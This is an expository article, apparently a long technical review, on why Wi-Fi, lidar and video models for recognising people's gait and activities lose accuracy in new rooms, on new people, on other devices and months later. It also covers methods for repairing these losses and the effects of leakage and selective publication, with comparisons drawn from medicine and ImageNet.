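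The treatment of the background is probably at least as important. For a depth camera, the software subtracts an image of the empty room before passing the data to the network. For lidar, it discards every point outside a box around the walker. The BFId network receives BFI that still includes the effects of the room, and furniture could have been moved over three months. Background removal doesn't explain the poor radar results, but the radar returned fewer than 1% as many points as the lidar, so it may have recorded too little of each person.

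The results change which sensors look like a privacy risk. In this experiment, thermal cameras, depth cameras and lidar all recognised people months later at least as well as video did from the hip-height viewpoint, although companies and researchers often promote them as more private. Wi-Fi recognised nobody, but a better method might find a lasting trace of a person in its signals. Todt and colleagues leave open whether the recognition systems or the signals caused the failure.

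### Transmitters after a restart

The radios' behavior, as well as the furniture, may have changed between November and February. A Wi-Fi measurement depends on the radios at both ends, and research on radio fingerprinting shows that a radio's signal can look different after a restart.

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter rather than a person, using small differences in its signal caused by manufacturing flaws. In the simplest digital signal, each bit should arrive as exactly +1 or −1. Real signals scatter around those values, in a pattern that differs between radios. Engineers hope to use this pattern to authenticate cheap devices that lack the battery power for cryptography.

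Earlier researchers had found that accuracy falls by about 50 percentage points when they train on one day and test on another, and most blamed changes in the surroundings. In *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023) excluded the effect of the surroundings by connecting six transmitters to one receiver by cable. They restarted the radios after every five-minute recording. When they trained a network to identify the transmitters on some rounds of recordings and tested it on another, average accuracy was between about 30% and 60%, compared with 17% for guessing. Training on more rounds did not help. When they instead recorded each transmitter for three days without a restart, the network misidentified only about 1% of samples, even when the training and test data came from different days.

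AlHazbi and colleagues conclude that restarting is a major cause of the loss of accuracy, but their second experiment has the same weakness as BFId. Each transmitter had a single unbroken recording, so the model could have identified a transmitter by anything peculiar to its recording. The near-perfect score might partly reflect this, in which case the restarts removed a cue that was not part of the transmitter's fingerprint.

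Their fix suggests that transmitters do have a lasting fingerprint. They grouped the samples into batches of 100,000 and turned each batch into pictures of the scatter. After training on five rounds separated by restarts, the network identified transmitters in a new round with over 90% accuracy, compared with about 35% from the raw samples. Over a wireless link inside a house, the pictures raised accuracy from about 45% to 85%. The raw-sample method had missed a lasting pattern, and methods that use BFI to identify people could be missing one too.

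Changing the receiver can reduce accuracy as much as a restart. *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range radio standard for small sensors. A network trained with a cheap receiver scored below 20% when tested with a different model of receiver, and guessing would score 10%. Accuracy on cheap receivers also fell by 40% over four days, probably because their electronics are unstable. When Shen and colleagues trained the network on several receivers and penalised it for learning features that reveal which receiver made the recording, it scored above 75% on all 20 receivers they tried.

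MultiGait wasn't designed to separate the effects of restarts, furniture and clothing. A study could isolate the effect of a restart by restarting the equipment halfway through a visit, while the volunteer keeps the same clothes on and the room stays unchanged.

### Activities of familiar and unfamiliar people

MultiGait also shows how much Wi-Fi activity recognition depends on having trained on the person being tested, with far more volunteers than the three in Varga's first audit. Todt and colleagues trained networks to distinguish four kinds of walk: normal, fast, with a backpack and with a crate. One experiment tested the networks on people absent from the training data, while the other included walks from every person in both the training and test sets. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

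From the hip-height viewpoint, BFI scored 64.7% on known people and 38.6% on new people, so its margin above chance fell by about two thirds. The gap was wider from the right-hand viewpoint, where it scored 81.5% on known people and 36.3% on new people.

For CSI the change was much smaller, from 41.1% to 43.2% at hip height, with margins of about 11 points on both figures. Todt and colleagues say that knowing the person significantly increased accuracy for both BFI and CSI. Their results support this for BFI, but only weakly for CSI, where the gain was under three points from three of the four viewpoints and 13 points from the fourth. The CSI network hardly learned the task in either experiment, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

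By contrast, the models using camera or lidar data scored roughly 90% or more on people who were not in their training data. A crate changes the outline of anyone who carries it, but its effect on a Wi-Fi signal depends on the carrier, the room and the position of the antennas.

Todt and colleagues used networks they had tuned for identifying people, so a model built to recognize activities would probably do better. That would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between known and new people, which used the same networks throughout.

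### Video gait from one dataset to another

Camera-based gait recognition loses accuracy when both the setting and the day change. A transfer test is available for Gait3D, a dataset of 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a large supermarket, where shoppers stop, turn, change speed and disappear behind shelves. GaitSet's drop from 84% on CASIA-B to 46% on GREW is not a transfer test, because researchers retrained the model for GREW.

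In *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and A Benchmark*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained GaitSet on one dataset and tested it on another without retraining. OU-LP, in the table, is an indoor dataset of about 4,000 people.

| Trained on | Tested on | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | Gait3D | 6.9% |
| OU-LP | Gait3D | 6.1% |
| GREW | Gait3D | 16.5% |
| Gait3D | CASIA-B | 66.7% |
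| Gait3D | OU-LP | 97.8% |
| Gait3D | GREW (1,000 people) | 43.9% |

GaitSet's accuracy fell from 84% on CASIA-B to 6.9% in the supermarket for two reasons. The first is that people are harder to recognise in the supermarket, partly because the gallery covers 1,000 people instead of 50. Even when Zheng and colleagues trained GaitSet on Gait3D, the supermarket dataset, it scored only 37% to 43%, depending on image size, so this difficulty accounts for a bit more than half of the 77-point fall. The rest is a failure to transfer, since the model trained on CASIA-B was less than a fifth as accurate in the supermarket as the model trained there.

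The loss was much smaller in the other direction. The network trained in the supermarket scored 97.8% on OU-LP, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on OU-LP itself. A single figure for how well gait recognition transfers would therefore mean little, because a network trained only on a clear indoor path fails among shelves, while one trained with shelves and odd camera angles has few problems on the clear path.

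These results are from 2022, for a method from 2019, and accuracy with retraining has risen a lot since then. The extended version of *Gait Recognition in the Wild* introduced a network called SPOSGait, which scored 75% on GREW and 65% on Gait3D. The best methods of 2025 score five points higher on GREW. SPOSGait was trained on each dataset before being tested on it, so neither of its scores measures transfer.

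The outdoor and supermarket benchmarks are also weak evidence of how well recognition works on another day. All the footage in GREW comes from a single day in July 2020, so most people probably wear the same clothes and carry the same bag in every recording. SPOSGait recognised 79% of people carrying a handbag and 62% of people carrying nothing. The outline of the bag probably helps the network find the same person again, because a handbag should make the task harder for a network that relies only on the way people walk.

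Gait3D covers seven days, but Zheng and colleagues first grouped the recordings with software that matches people by their appearance. Human annotators then removed the mistakes from each group. A shopper who returned another day in a different coat could easily have been counted as a second person. So MultiGait's 59% for video, although it comes from a laboratory, is a better guide to recognition months later than any score on the two larger datasets.

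### Strangers and crowds

Most of these experiments also simplify the task by testing only people who are already on the system's list. The BFId network always outputs one of its 161 names, even if the walker is a stranger. In GREW and Gait3D, every probe has a match in the gallery. Most people who pass a camera at a railway station aren't on any list, so a system used there also has to detect when nobody matches.

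Suppose 10,000 people pass a sensor in a day and five of them are wanted. The system detects 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then raises

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct alarms

9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alarms

Fewer than a third of the alarms are correct, although the system is right about 99.9% of the people who pass. The share would be lower if wanted people were rarer. With only one in the crowd, there would be about 11 false alarms for each correct one.

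A longer list can also produce more false alarms. The example assumes that 0.1% is the chance of wrongly matching a passer-by to anyone on the list. If 0.1% is instead the chance for each name, and errors for different names are independent, a list of five gives about 50 false alarms a day. With 500 names, the system would flag 39% of innocent passers-by, or roughly 3,900 people a day.

In published results, accuracy falls as the number of people grows. SPOSGait scored 83% on GREW with 1,000 people in the test, 80% with 2,000 and 75% with 6,000. When the researchers added 233,857 recordings of other people to the gallery, it scored 69%. Some radio methods do worse. FreeSense, an early Wi-Fi system, had a published accuracy of 89% on six people. In MultiGait it scored between 63% and 92% with six people, depending on the viewpoint, but between 19% and 35% with everyone included. Both of those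 ranges come from a single session, so the larger group alone caused the drop.

For most alarms in the example to be correct, the rate of false matches would have to fall below 0.045%. Even if a system made no false matches in testing, a researcher would need to test it on about 6,700 strangers to be 95% confident that its true rate is that low. The Karlsruhe datasets have about 200 people each. GREW has enough people, but its benchmark puts the strangers in the gallery and never tests whether the system would mistake one of them for somebody on the list.

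## The case that the loss can be repaired

A failed transfer test can show that a model doesn't work in a new place, but not that the signal there lacks the information the model needs. Someone who wants the system to work can adjust the model after moving it, much as people fine-tune language models for tasks the models first handled badly.

When a sensing model fails in a new place, training a second model there shows whether the data from that place contains the necessary information. *WiTTA-Bench*, a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, includes recordings of seven activities in three rooms. Networks were about 99% accurate when tested in the room where they were trained, but averaged 31% in a different room. The recordings from the second room evidently contained enough to tell running from sitting down, because a network trained there could do it. Researchers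 still disagree about how much effort it takes to get the first network to do the same.

### Features that leave out the room

One remedy is to remove the room's effect from the data before the network receives it. *SHARP* (Meneghello, Garlisi and colleagues, 2021) does this using Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving reflector causes. A stationary object, such as a wardrobe, causes no shift wherever it stands. If the length of a signal's path changes by r metres per second, the signal's phase turns r/λ times a second, where λ is the wavelength. Someone walking at 1 metre per second straight towards both devices shortens the path by 2 metres per second, which at a wavelength of 5.8 cm makes about 35 turns a second.

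Imperfect clocks in the transmitter and receiver add an error to the phase of every packet, and this error hides the turning. SHARP's software therefore estimates the separate paths within each measurement. They all carry the same error ε, so subtracting the phase of the strongest path removes it:

(φₚ + ε) − (φ₁ + ε) = φₚ − φ₁

The software then finds the rates of turning in 31 consecutive measurements, which cover about a fifth of a second. It stacks 340 of these results into a picture of two seconds of movement. A neural network classifies the picture from each of four antennas, and the software combines the four answers.

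Meneghello and colleagues trained the network on one man in one bedroom, where it distinguished between an empty room, sitting, walking, running and jumping with 99.6% accuracy. With a different person, on a different day, in a university laboratory, it scored 96.0%, so it retained about 95% of its accuracy above chance. The phase cleaning was essential, because with a more common cleaning method, accuracy was 60% both in the laboratory and in the original bedroom on another day.

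Two details weaken the claim that SHARP works for any person in any room. When Meneghello and colleagues added three more activities, SHARP still scored 95.4% in a new room, but the test used the same man whose data had trained it. The network also separated sitting from an empty room almost perfectly in every test, although, according to the paper, a motionless person leaves no Doppler trace. The volunteers may have fidgeted, or the network may have used some other difference between the recordings.

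Cominelli and colleagues tested SHARP on their own recordings. With the same person in the same room, it recognised the original five activities with almost 90% accuracy, and most of its errors were between walking and running. On twelve activities it scored just over 60%. When only the room changed, its best results were slightly better than guessing. Cominelli and colleagues give no figure for that test and don't say whether it used five activities or twelve, so the score from guessing could be either 20% or about 8%.

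Their test should have been the easier one, since the person and the day stayed the same. They suspect the rooms explain the failure. SHARP's rooms were all of similar size, while theirs were a medium-sized laboratory, a small cluttered office and a large hall. Using Doppler shift removes reflections that come straight from furniture, but some of the signal bounces off a moving body and then a wall, and those paths depend on both the movement and the room.

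The training data also differed, since Meneghello and colleagues used recordings from three days, while Cominelli and colleagues seem to have used a single 80-second recording of each activity. Cominelli and colleagues also had to adapt SHARP's preprocessing to newer Wi-Fi equipment. A flaw in the adapted phase cleaning could have greatly reduced accuracy, but the system still worked in most cases with a new person or on a later day in the same room, so the cleaning was probably adequate.

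Each study covers only three people and three rooms, and both results may be right. A Doppler model could transfer from a bedroom to a living room but fail between an office and a hall, in which case it wouldn't be independent of the environment.

Doppler shift also depends on where the devices are. Widar3.0, the 2019 system behind the gesture dataset of the same name, combines several links to get around this. For a hand moving with velocity v, each link supplies one equation,

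f = v · (u₁ + u₂) / λ

where f is the rate of turning, ignoring its sign, and u₁ and u₂ point to the hand from the two devices. With links in different positions, software can solve for v. It then expresses the velocity relative to the way the person is facing, so that pushing forwards gives the same result whether they face the door or the window. This requires an estimate of where the person is and which way they face.

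According to *Beyond Physical Labels*, Widar3.0 recognises six gestures with 79% accuracy in familiar conditions and 62% in a new room, so it keeps about 73% of its above-chance accuracy. When the room and the person's orientation both change, it scores 44%. Even in familiar conditions, its accuracy is low compared with most later methods, which exceed 97% on the same dataset. Hand-designed features remove useful information along with the effects of the room.

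*Beyond Physical Labels* introduces GesFi, a system that learns its own features from pictures of Doppler shift and phase. It sorts the training recordings into groups with similar signals, then penalises the network for features that reveal a recording's group. The repair looks complete on the Widar3.0 dataset, where GesFi scored 99.7% in familiar conditions and 99.3% in new rooms. On XRF55, a dataset with 39 people and eight gestures, it fell from 92% to 62% in new rooms.

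The researchers also trained GesFi on Widar3.0 and tested it on their own recordings. It scored 40%, compared with 20% for guessing among five gestures. The new recordings were harder, because other people were moving nearby and the volunteers made their gestures vertically instead of horizontally. Even when trained on them, GesFi reached only 63%. Still, its 99.3% accuracy in the rooms of one dataset poorly predicted its accuracy in a room outside that dataset.

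### A minute of labelled recordings

The user can also adapt the system to a new room with a few labeled examples. In *ReWis*, Bahadori, Ashdown and Restuccia (2022) trained a network in an office to turn three seconds of CSI into a list of numbers. In a new room, the user performs each activity for about 15 seconds and labels it on a phone, which gives five examples per activity. The software averages each activity's five lists into a prototype and gives each new recording the label of the nearest prototype, without retraining the network.

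With three receivers of four antennas each, the system distinguished an empty room, standing, walking and jumping with about 99% accuracy in two new rooms, a meeting room and a classroom. With one receiver and one antenna, it scored 87% in the original office and 78% and 80% in the new rooms, so it kept more than 85% of its accuracy above chance. An ordinary network of similar size lost more than 45% of its accuracy in the new rooms.

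The test was easier than a real installation would be. Bahadori and colleagues drew the labelled examples and the test recordings at random from the same pool, which apparently covered ten sessions at least two hours apart. On average, five random examples would come from about four of those sessions, while a user setting up the system supplies examples from only one. The same two volunteers also appeared throughout.

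Labels may also go out of date. Cominelli and colleagues found that within hours or a day, SHARP lost some accuracy on the same person in the same room, about as much as it lost on a new person. The 99% in ReWis is therefore probably too high for the week after installation, and a user might have to repeat the minute of labelling occasionally.

### Adapting without labels

Labelled recordings can't always be collected from a new setting, because some people won't perform for a sensor and others don't know it is there. *WiTTA-Bench* compares 20 methods that adapt a trained network using only unlabelled recordings from the new setting. Ten work online, adjusting the network as each small batch of recordings arrives. Several of these change only 480 numbers, which rescale the signal inside the network.

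The other ten are offline methods, which go through all the new recordings many times. In a typical one, the network predicts a label for each recording. The software averages the recordings that share a label, relabels each recording to match the nearest average, trains the network on these labels and repeats the process. The labels improve with each round if enough of the first predictions are right, but otherwise the network trains on its own mistakes.

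The researchers used WiHAR-Dual, which they collected and which has seven people and seven activities, and CSLOS, which has 30 people and twelve activities. The table averages the published results over all the pairings of each kind, and the last two columns give the method with the highest average.

| What changed | Dataset | Guessing | Familiar conditions | No adaptation | Best online method | Best offline method |
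|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | WiHAR-Dual | 14% | 99% | 31% | 38% | 75% |
| Room | CSLOS | 8% | 98% | 32% | 34% | 37% |
| Person | CSLOS | 8% | 98% | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| Device | WiHAR-Dual | 14% | 99% | 15% | 23% | 37% |

The 75% figure is the best evidence for repair without labels. On WiHAR-Dual, an offline method called SHOT++ raised the share of above-chance accuracy retained in a new room from 19% to 71%. On CSLOS, the best method raised it only from 26% to 32%. CSLOS has more activities and about a fifth as many recordings per room. It also seems to have used different people in each room, so a new room also meant new people.

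A user without labelled recordings would have trouble choosing a method. BAIT, the best offline method for new rooms on CSLOS, averaged 58% on WiHAR-Dual, 17 points below SHOT++. Some methods reduced accuracy, such as CoTTA, an online method that lowered the average in WiHAR-Dual's new rooms from 31% to 26%. The user might not notice such a drop, because they can't measure accuracy without labels.

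The successful repair also used a lot of data, as SHOT++ had 4,949 four-second recordings for each room, or five and a half hours. All seven activities were equally common in those recordings, which suits a method that favours answers spread evenly over the activities. At home, people sit down more often than they jump. The researchers also seem to have measured accuracy on the same recordings they used for adaptation, so the 75% may not hold the next day. Computing time was a smaller obstacle, at about 13 minutes on a server with high-end graphics cards.

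Moving to a different Wi-Fi card reduced accuracy to chance, and the best offline method recovered less than half of the original accuracy. WiTTA-Bench attributes this to hardware differences that distort all of the network's features, whereas a new room mainly alters the pattern of reflections. A simpler remedy is to install the same hardware everywhere, which a manufacturer can do but someone eavesdropping on a neighbour's devices can't.

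### More varied training data

If a network is trained on data from enough places, a new place may no longer be unusual. GaitSet seemed to be an example, because it did well on a clean indoor dataset after training on Gait3D, which was recorded in a supermarket. Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit with a newer network, DeepGaitV2. After training on Gait3D, it scored 77% on that dataset, 54% on CASIA-B, 45% on OU-MVLP and 35% on GREW. OU-MVLP is also a clean indoor dataset, but it has 14 camera angles and more than 5,000 people in its test set, which may explain why GaitSet's success did not carry over to it.

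Zhou and colleagues also trained DeepGaitV2 on three datasets together and tested it on the fourth.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the best single other dataset | Trained on all three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 89.7% | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| OU-MVLP | 91.9% | 44.7% | 48.6% |
| Gait3D | 76.6% | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| GREW | 75.3% | 35.2% | 36.7% |

Zhou and colleagues call the gains from mixing datasets substantial, citing an improvement of nearly ten points on Gait3D. That figure compares the mixture with training on OU-MVLP alone, which does worse than training on GREW alone. Compared with the best single dataset, mixing adds between 1.5 and 4 points on three datasets and loses 3 points on CASIA-B.

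Mixing datasets works much better when they include data from the place where the system will run. One network trained on all four datasets came within seven points of the specialised network on each. An operator can therefore use a single model at many sites if labelled recordings are available from all of them.

Varied training data can help a lot when it covers the condition that will change. In *Beyond Physical Labels*, GesFi scored 66% on a new orientation after training on one orientation, 82% after two and 93% after three. Orientation is fairly easy to cover because a person can face only a limited range of directions, while rooms differ in far more ways.

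Researchers can also create variety by altering recordings they already have. In *WISE-HAR*, Arshad, Zahra and Shahzad (2026) shifted, stretched and brightened pictures of Wi-Fi signals and trained five networks on the results. They had about 400 unique samples of an empty room, walking, and walking while waving. The combined networks scored 94.87% in the original conditions, 93.50% when a wall blocked the direct path and 92.80% with another type of antenna. Arshad and colleagues conclude from these losses of 1.37 and 2.07 points that the method generalises extremely well.

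The test sets are too small to support that conclusion. Each contains 45 or 46 samples, so one error changes the score by about two points, and both losses amount to roughly one error or less. The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is more than nine points either way, so the true loss could be zero or ten points. The published scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. With 46 samples, 43 correct answers give 93.5% and 44 give 95.7%, so 94.87% is possible only as an average over several runs.

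The splits are also narrow, because they separate clear paths from blocked ones and one antenna from another, but not one person from another. Arshad and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset probably covers few people and that accuracy on new people may differ. The results are compatible with good transfer to a blocked path, but they provide no evidence about accuracy on a new person in another building.

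Artificial variety has worked better for identifying radio transmitters. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, began with unlabelled packets from a few dozen LoRa transmitters. They made two versions of each packet by simulating different echoes and noise inside a building, and trained a network to produce similar numbers for both. They then fine-tuned it on labelled packets from the ten transmitters it had to identify.

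With 20 labelled packets per transmitter, the first stage of training raised accuracy from 26% to 77% in one test with a clear path. In another test, with a receiver absent from training, it raised accuracy from 75% to 89%. Ma and colleagues also report over 90% accuracy with 20 packets per transmitter in changing conditions without a clear path. With 200 packets, the first stage made almost no difference, so its main benefit is to reduce the amount of labelling needed.

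Ma and colleagues recorded the labelled packets for their own dataset with each transmitter a metre from the receiver, then tested the network while someone carried the transmitter around a building. The network therefore coped with new surroundings without any recordings made there.

This success may not extend to sensing people. A transmitter's fingerprint arises before the signal enters the room, so a network can learn to ignore whatever the room does to the signal. A person, like the furniture, affects the signal only by changing the paths it takes through the room, so a network that learned to ignore those paths would also miss the person.

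### Who could pay for the repair

A shop has access to its own premises, so it can install the hardware that the manufacturer used for training, and staff can record labelled examples after closing time. This could work well for detecting what the staff are doing, but Wi-Fi activity recognition is usually less accurate on new people, such as customers. To recognise regular customers by name, the shop would have to label recordings of them with their names, which it could take from loyalty cards used at the till. It would also have to keep collecting these recordings, because none of the Wi-Fi methods in MultiGait recognised people months later, and a camera would probably be cheaper.

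A state can afford to label more data than anyone else. It can match recordings to identity documents, film the same people on many days, and train a model on data from every site it watches, so that the model doesn't have to work in unfamiliar places. The cost grows with the number of sites, so repairing the loss this way is more practical for a few dozen railway stations than for every street.

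A stalker outside a home can record unencrypted BFI for months, but they can't choose the devices or ask the residents to perform labelled activities. They could try adapting a model without labels, but the one large success in WiTTA-Bench used the same hardware and equal amounts of each activity. Detecting that somebody is moving about would be much easier than recognising what they are doing.

A stalker who lives with the victim faces far fewer obstacles. They can place several receivers around the home, watch what the victim does and label the recordings. They can also repeat this whenever someone moves the furniture.

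## How often benchmark results fail in new conditions

Nobody appears to have counted how often Wi-Fi or gait recognition models fail in new conditions. A proper count would test a random sample of published models with new rooms, people or devices and record how many lost accuracy. Researchers have instead published lists of earlier studies, surveys of datasets and many impressions. Better counts from medicine and a few other fields suggest that most models lose some accuracy in new conditions, but the size of the loss varies so much that knowing how often it occurs is of little use on its own.

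### How many Wi-Fi studies test new conditions

The closest thing to a count for Wi-Fi is a table in *XAI2CSI* covering 14 earlier studies of activity recognition. Six studies tested their models only in the conditions used for training, and the other eight tried at least one change. Seven of those eight tried both new rooms and new people, and three also moved the receiver. The table has no column for new hardware.

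Eight out of 14 is 57%, but the true share could easily be lower. The 14 studies were not chosen at random, and a paper about failures in new conditions is likely to cite earlier papers on the same subject. Even a random sample of 14 would be consistent with a true share between about a third and four fifths. ImgFi, one of the six methods without such a test, lost more than half of its published precision in Varga's audit.

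The survey by Wang and colleagues is much larger, with over 200 papers, but we can't use it to estimate the share of benchmark results that fail in new conditions either, because every paper in it is about coping with such conditions. Many of the methods it reviews also adapt the model with recordings from the new setting, so their results don't come from transfer tests.

The public datasets limit how much testing is possible. *A survey on CSI-based Wi-Fi sensing datasets and models* (Guarino, Carra and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 of them. Thirteen each cover a single environment, so none of these can be used alone to test a model in a new room. Most of the 29 include between three and ten people, and only eight entries include any information about when the recordings took place or how many days they covered. Most were recorded with the same model of Intel network card, so even a test on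 a second dataset often involves the same hardware. UT-HAR, one of the two most popular datasets, contains six people in one office. It is used in 15 of the 51 studies that the survey lists as having public data or code, although some of the 15 add other recordings.

Several papers assert that most researchers test only in familiar conditions. Arshad and colleagues say this and put the usual loss in a new room at 20–30%. According to *The Universal Language of CSI* (2026), most work still relies on a single dataset collected under fixed settings. *A Survey of Commodity WiFi Sensing in 10 Years* (2021) complained that researchers validated each system only in its own setup. Given the state of the datasets, these papers are probably right, but none of them gives a count, and the two more recent ones also propose a remedy for the problem they describe.

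Even studies that test new conditions may test them narrowly. *PINsight* (2026) examines WiKI-Eve, a leading attack that infers what people type on a phone from Wi-Fi signals. WiKI-Eve's developers tested it with 20 people, six environments and six device models, but they held out only one factor at a time. They never tested it on a new person using a new phone in a new place, which is what an attacker targeting a stranger would face. Without a joint test, nobody knows how the losses in accuracy combine, but if each change alone left the model with 80% of its above-chance accuracy and the losses multiplied, all three together would leave 51%.

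Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that many studies of Wi-Fi identification publish only basic accuracy figures. These averages can look fine even when the system fails for particular users.

### How selective publication distorts the count

Even a complete count of published transfer tests would mislead, because researchers choose which results to publish. Suppose 100 teams test a model in a new room and 60 of them see a large loss. If 90% of the 40 successful teams publish but only 30% of the other 60 do, readers see 36 successes and 18 failures, which is a failure rate of 33% instead of the true 60%.

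Papers that propose a fix for the accuracy loss bias the count in the other direction, because they need a large loss to fix. In *FuseFi* (2025), accuracy on Wi-Fi activities fell from 96.9% to 41.6% for people absent from the training data. The paper's fix, which uses five labelled four-second recordings of each activity from the new person, raised accuracy to 91.3%. A team without a fix would have had less reason to publish the 41.6%. Auditors probably add to this bias, because they are more likely to check a result that looks too good than a modest one.

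These biases act in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger for Wi-Fi. One way to avoid them is to choose the list of things to check before looking at any results.

### Counts from other fields

In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) checked whether the test set is independent of the training set in all 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard collection for classifying time series such as heartbeats and gestures. They found that 41 datasets (32%) fail this check. In 17 of the 41, at least one test recording is identical to a training recording. The other 24 divide people or recording sessions between the training and test sets in a way that is wrong for the task. Another 65 datasets lack the information needed to check for shared people or sessions, so 32% is a minimum.

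One of the faulty datasets contains muscle signals from five people grasping objects, and all five appear in both the training and test sets. Varga found the same fault in Wi-Fi data. In another dataset, the task is to tell which of two dates a heartbeat recording comes from. The curators treated the date as something a model could learn to detect, and detecting it can inflate a model's scores when the model is supposed to be learning something else.

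The audit counts faulty tests rather than models that failed. Swelam and colleagues removed the duplicate recordings, retrained one standard method, and found that duplication had inflated its accuracy on several datasets. They don't estimate how much the other faults raise accuracy.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives a broader but looser count. It compiles reviews that found data leakage, covering 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The total shows that leakage is widespread, but it isn't a rate, because nobody knows how many papers a similar search would find free of leakage.

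The closest available evidence on frequency comes from medicine, where reviewers have counted both how often researchers test on outside data and how often performance then falls. The best counts are a few years old and concern medical images. *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Diagnostic Analysis of Medical Images* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2019) found that only 6% of 516 studies included an outside test. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) examined 86 algorithms that did have one and found that performance fell for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the 86 and by at least 0.10 for 24%. These performance figures cover only published outside tests, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

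A sepsis model used in hospitals shows what a large fall in performance means in practice. Epic, an American health records company, sells the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold examined, the model raised alarms for 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Part of the gap in AUC may come from different definitions of sepsis, which researchers have never fully agreed on.

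More recent evidence suggests that Epic's model was not unusual. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction models* (2025) covers 91 studies. Some use a score that rewards timely alarms and penalises false ones, and a system that never raises an alarm gets 0. The median score was 0.38 on data from familiar hospitals and −0.16 on outside data, which is worse than never raising an alarm. The two medians may come from partly different models, so the drop for any one model could be smaller.

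### When a benchmark ranks models correctly but overstates them all

A benchmark can still be useful when scores fall in new conditions, because it may still rank the models correctly. The classic demonstration used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76% to 63%.

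The order of the models hardly changed between the two test sets, and a gain of one point on the old set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the explanation many people suspected, that newer models had become tuned to the old test set because researchers had reused it for years. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new set.

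Much of the fall in accuracy may have come from how the test set was remade. Recht and colleagues chose photographs by how often annotators agreed with the label, but they estimated this from only a few annotators per photograph, so some ambiguous photographs got in by chance and made the new test set harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), which left 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall unexplained.

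The changes in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), are closer to those that occur in use, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and satellite images from later years. On one dataset, Camelyon17, a standard network detected tumours in tissue samples with 93% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70% at a new one. *WILDS* can't be used to estimate how common such losses are, because its datasets were chosen for changes that cause large ones. The paper also describes changes that were left out because accuracy barely fell, including some in online reviews and driving footage.

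Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on pairs of old and new test sets, including several from WILDS. On most pairs, the models lay close to a straight line:

z(new) = a × z(old) + b

Here z is a rescaled accuracy, called a probit. It is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the area to the left equals the accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, going from 97% to 98% counts for more than going from 60% to 61%, because it is harder.

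Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. Models that score 80%, 90% and 95% in the old conditions score about 63%, 78% and 87% in the new ones. The benchmark overstates the accuracy of all three models, and the weakest by the most, but it ranks them correctly. A researcher can therefore use it to pick the best model, but a hospital can't use it to tell whether that model is good enough unless somebody has already measured a and b for a similar change.

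The linear relation between accuracy in familiar and new conditions doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation on Camelyon17, where models with similar accuracy at the old hospitals differed widely at the new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports cases where models that did better in familiar conditions did worse in new ones. This can happen when a model gains its last few points of accuracy from a cue that exists only in the old setting.

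XAI2CSI trained networks to recognise five activities from Wi-Fi recordings that Cominelli and colleagues had made of three people in three rooms. The networks used amplitude, differences in phase between antennas, or both. When the training data included every setting, they reached 88% to 98% accuracy, and those using amplitude did best. With a new person, those using amplitude still did best, but no network exceeded 65%. In a new room, those using phase did slightly better, but no network exceeded 28% and guessing gives 20%, so this difference means little.

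Near-perfect scores, like those of the video systems in MultiGait within a single session, can't be used to rank models. Leakage can also produce a false ranking, because the model that best exploits the leak comes first. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple and much older statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

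### How often and how far

The table separates how often performance fell in new settings from how much above-chance performance remained, because a count of falls treats a two-point loss the same as a complete loss. FuseFi's labelling time of about two minutes, with five four-second recordings per activity, implies six activities and a chance level of about 17%. The sepsis row gives AUC instead of accuracy.

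| Test | How often performance fell | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Chance | Retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: radiology, outside data | 70 of 86 algorithms | varies | varies | varies | unknown |
| Recht and colleagues: ResNet-50, new photographs | every model tested | 76% | 63% | 0.1% | 83% |
| WILDS: tumour detection, new hospital | one standard network | 93% | 70% | 50% | 47% |
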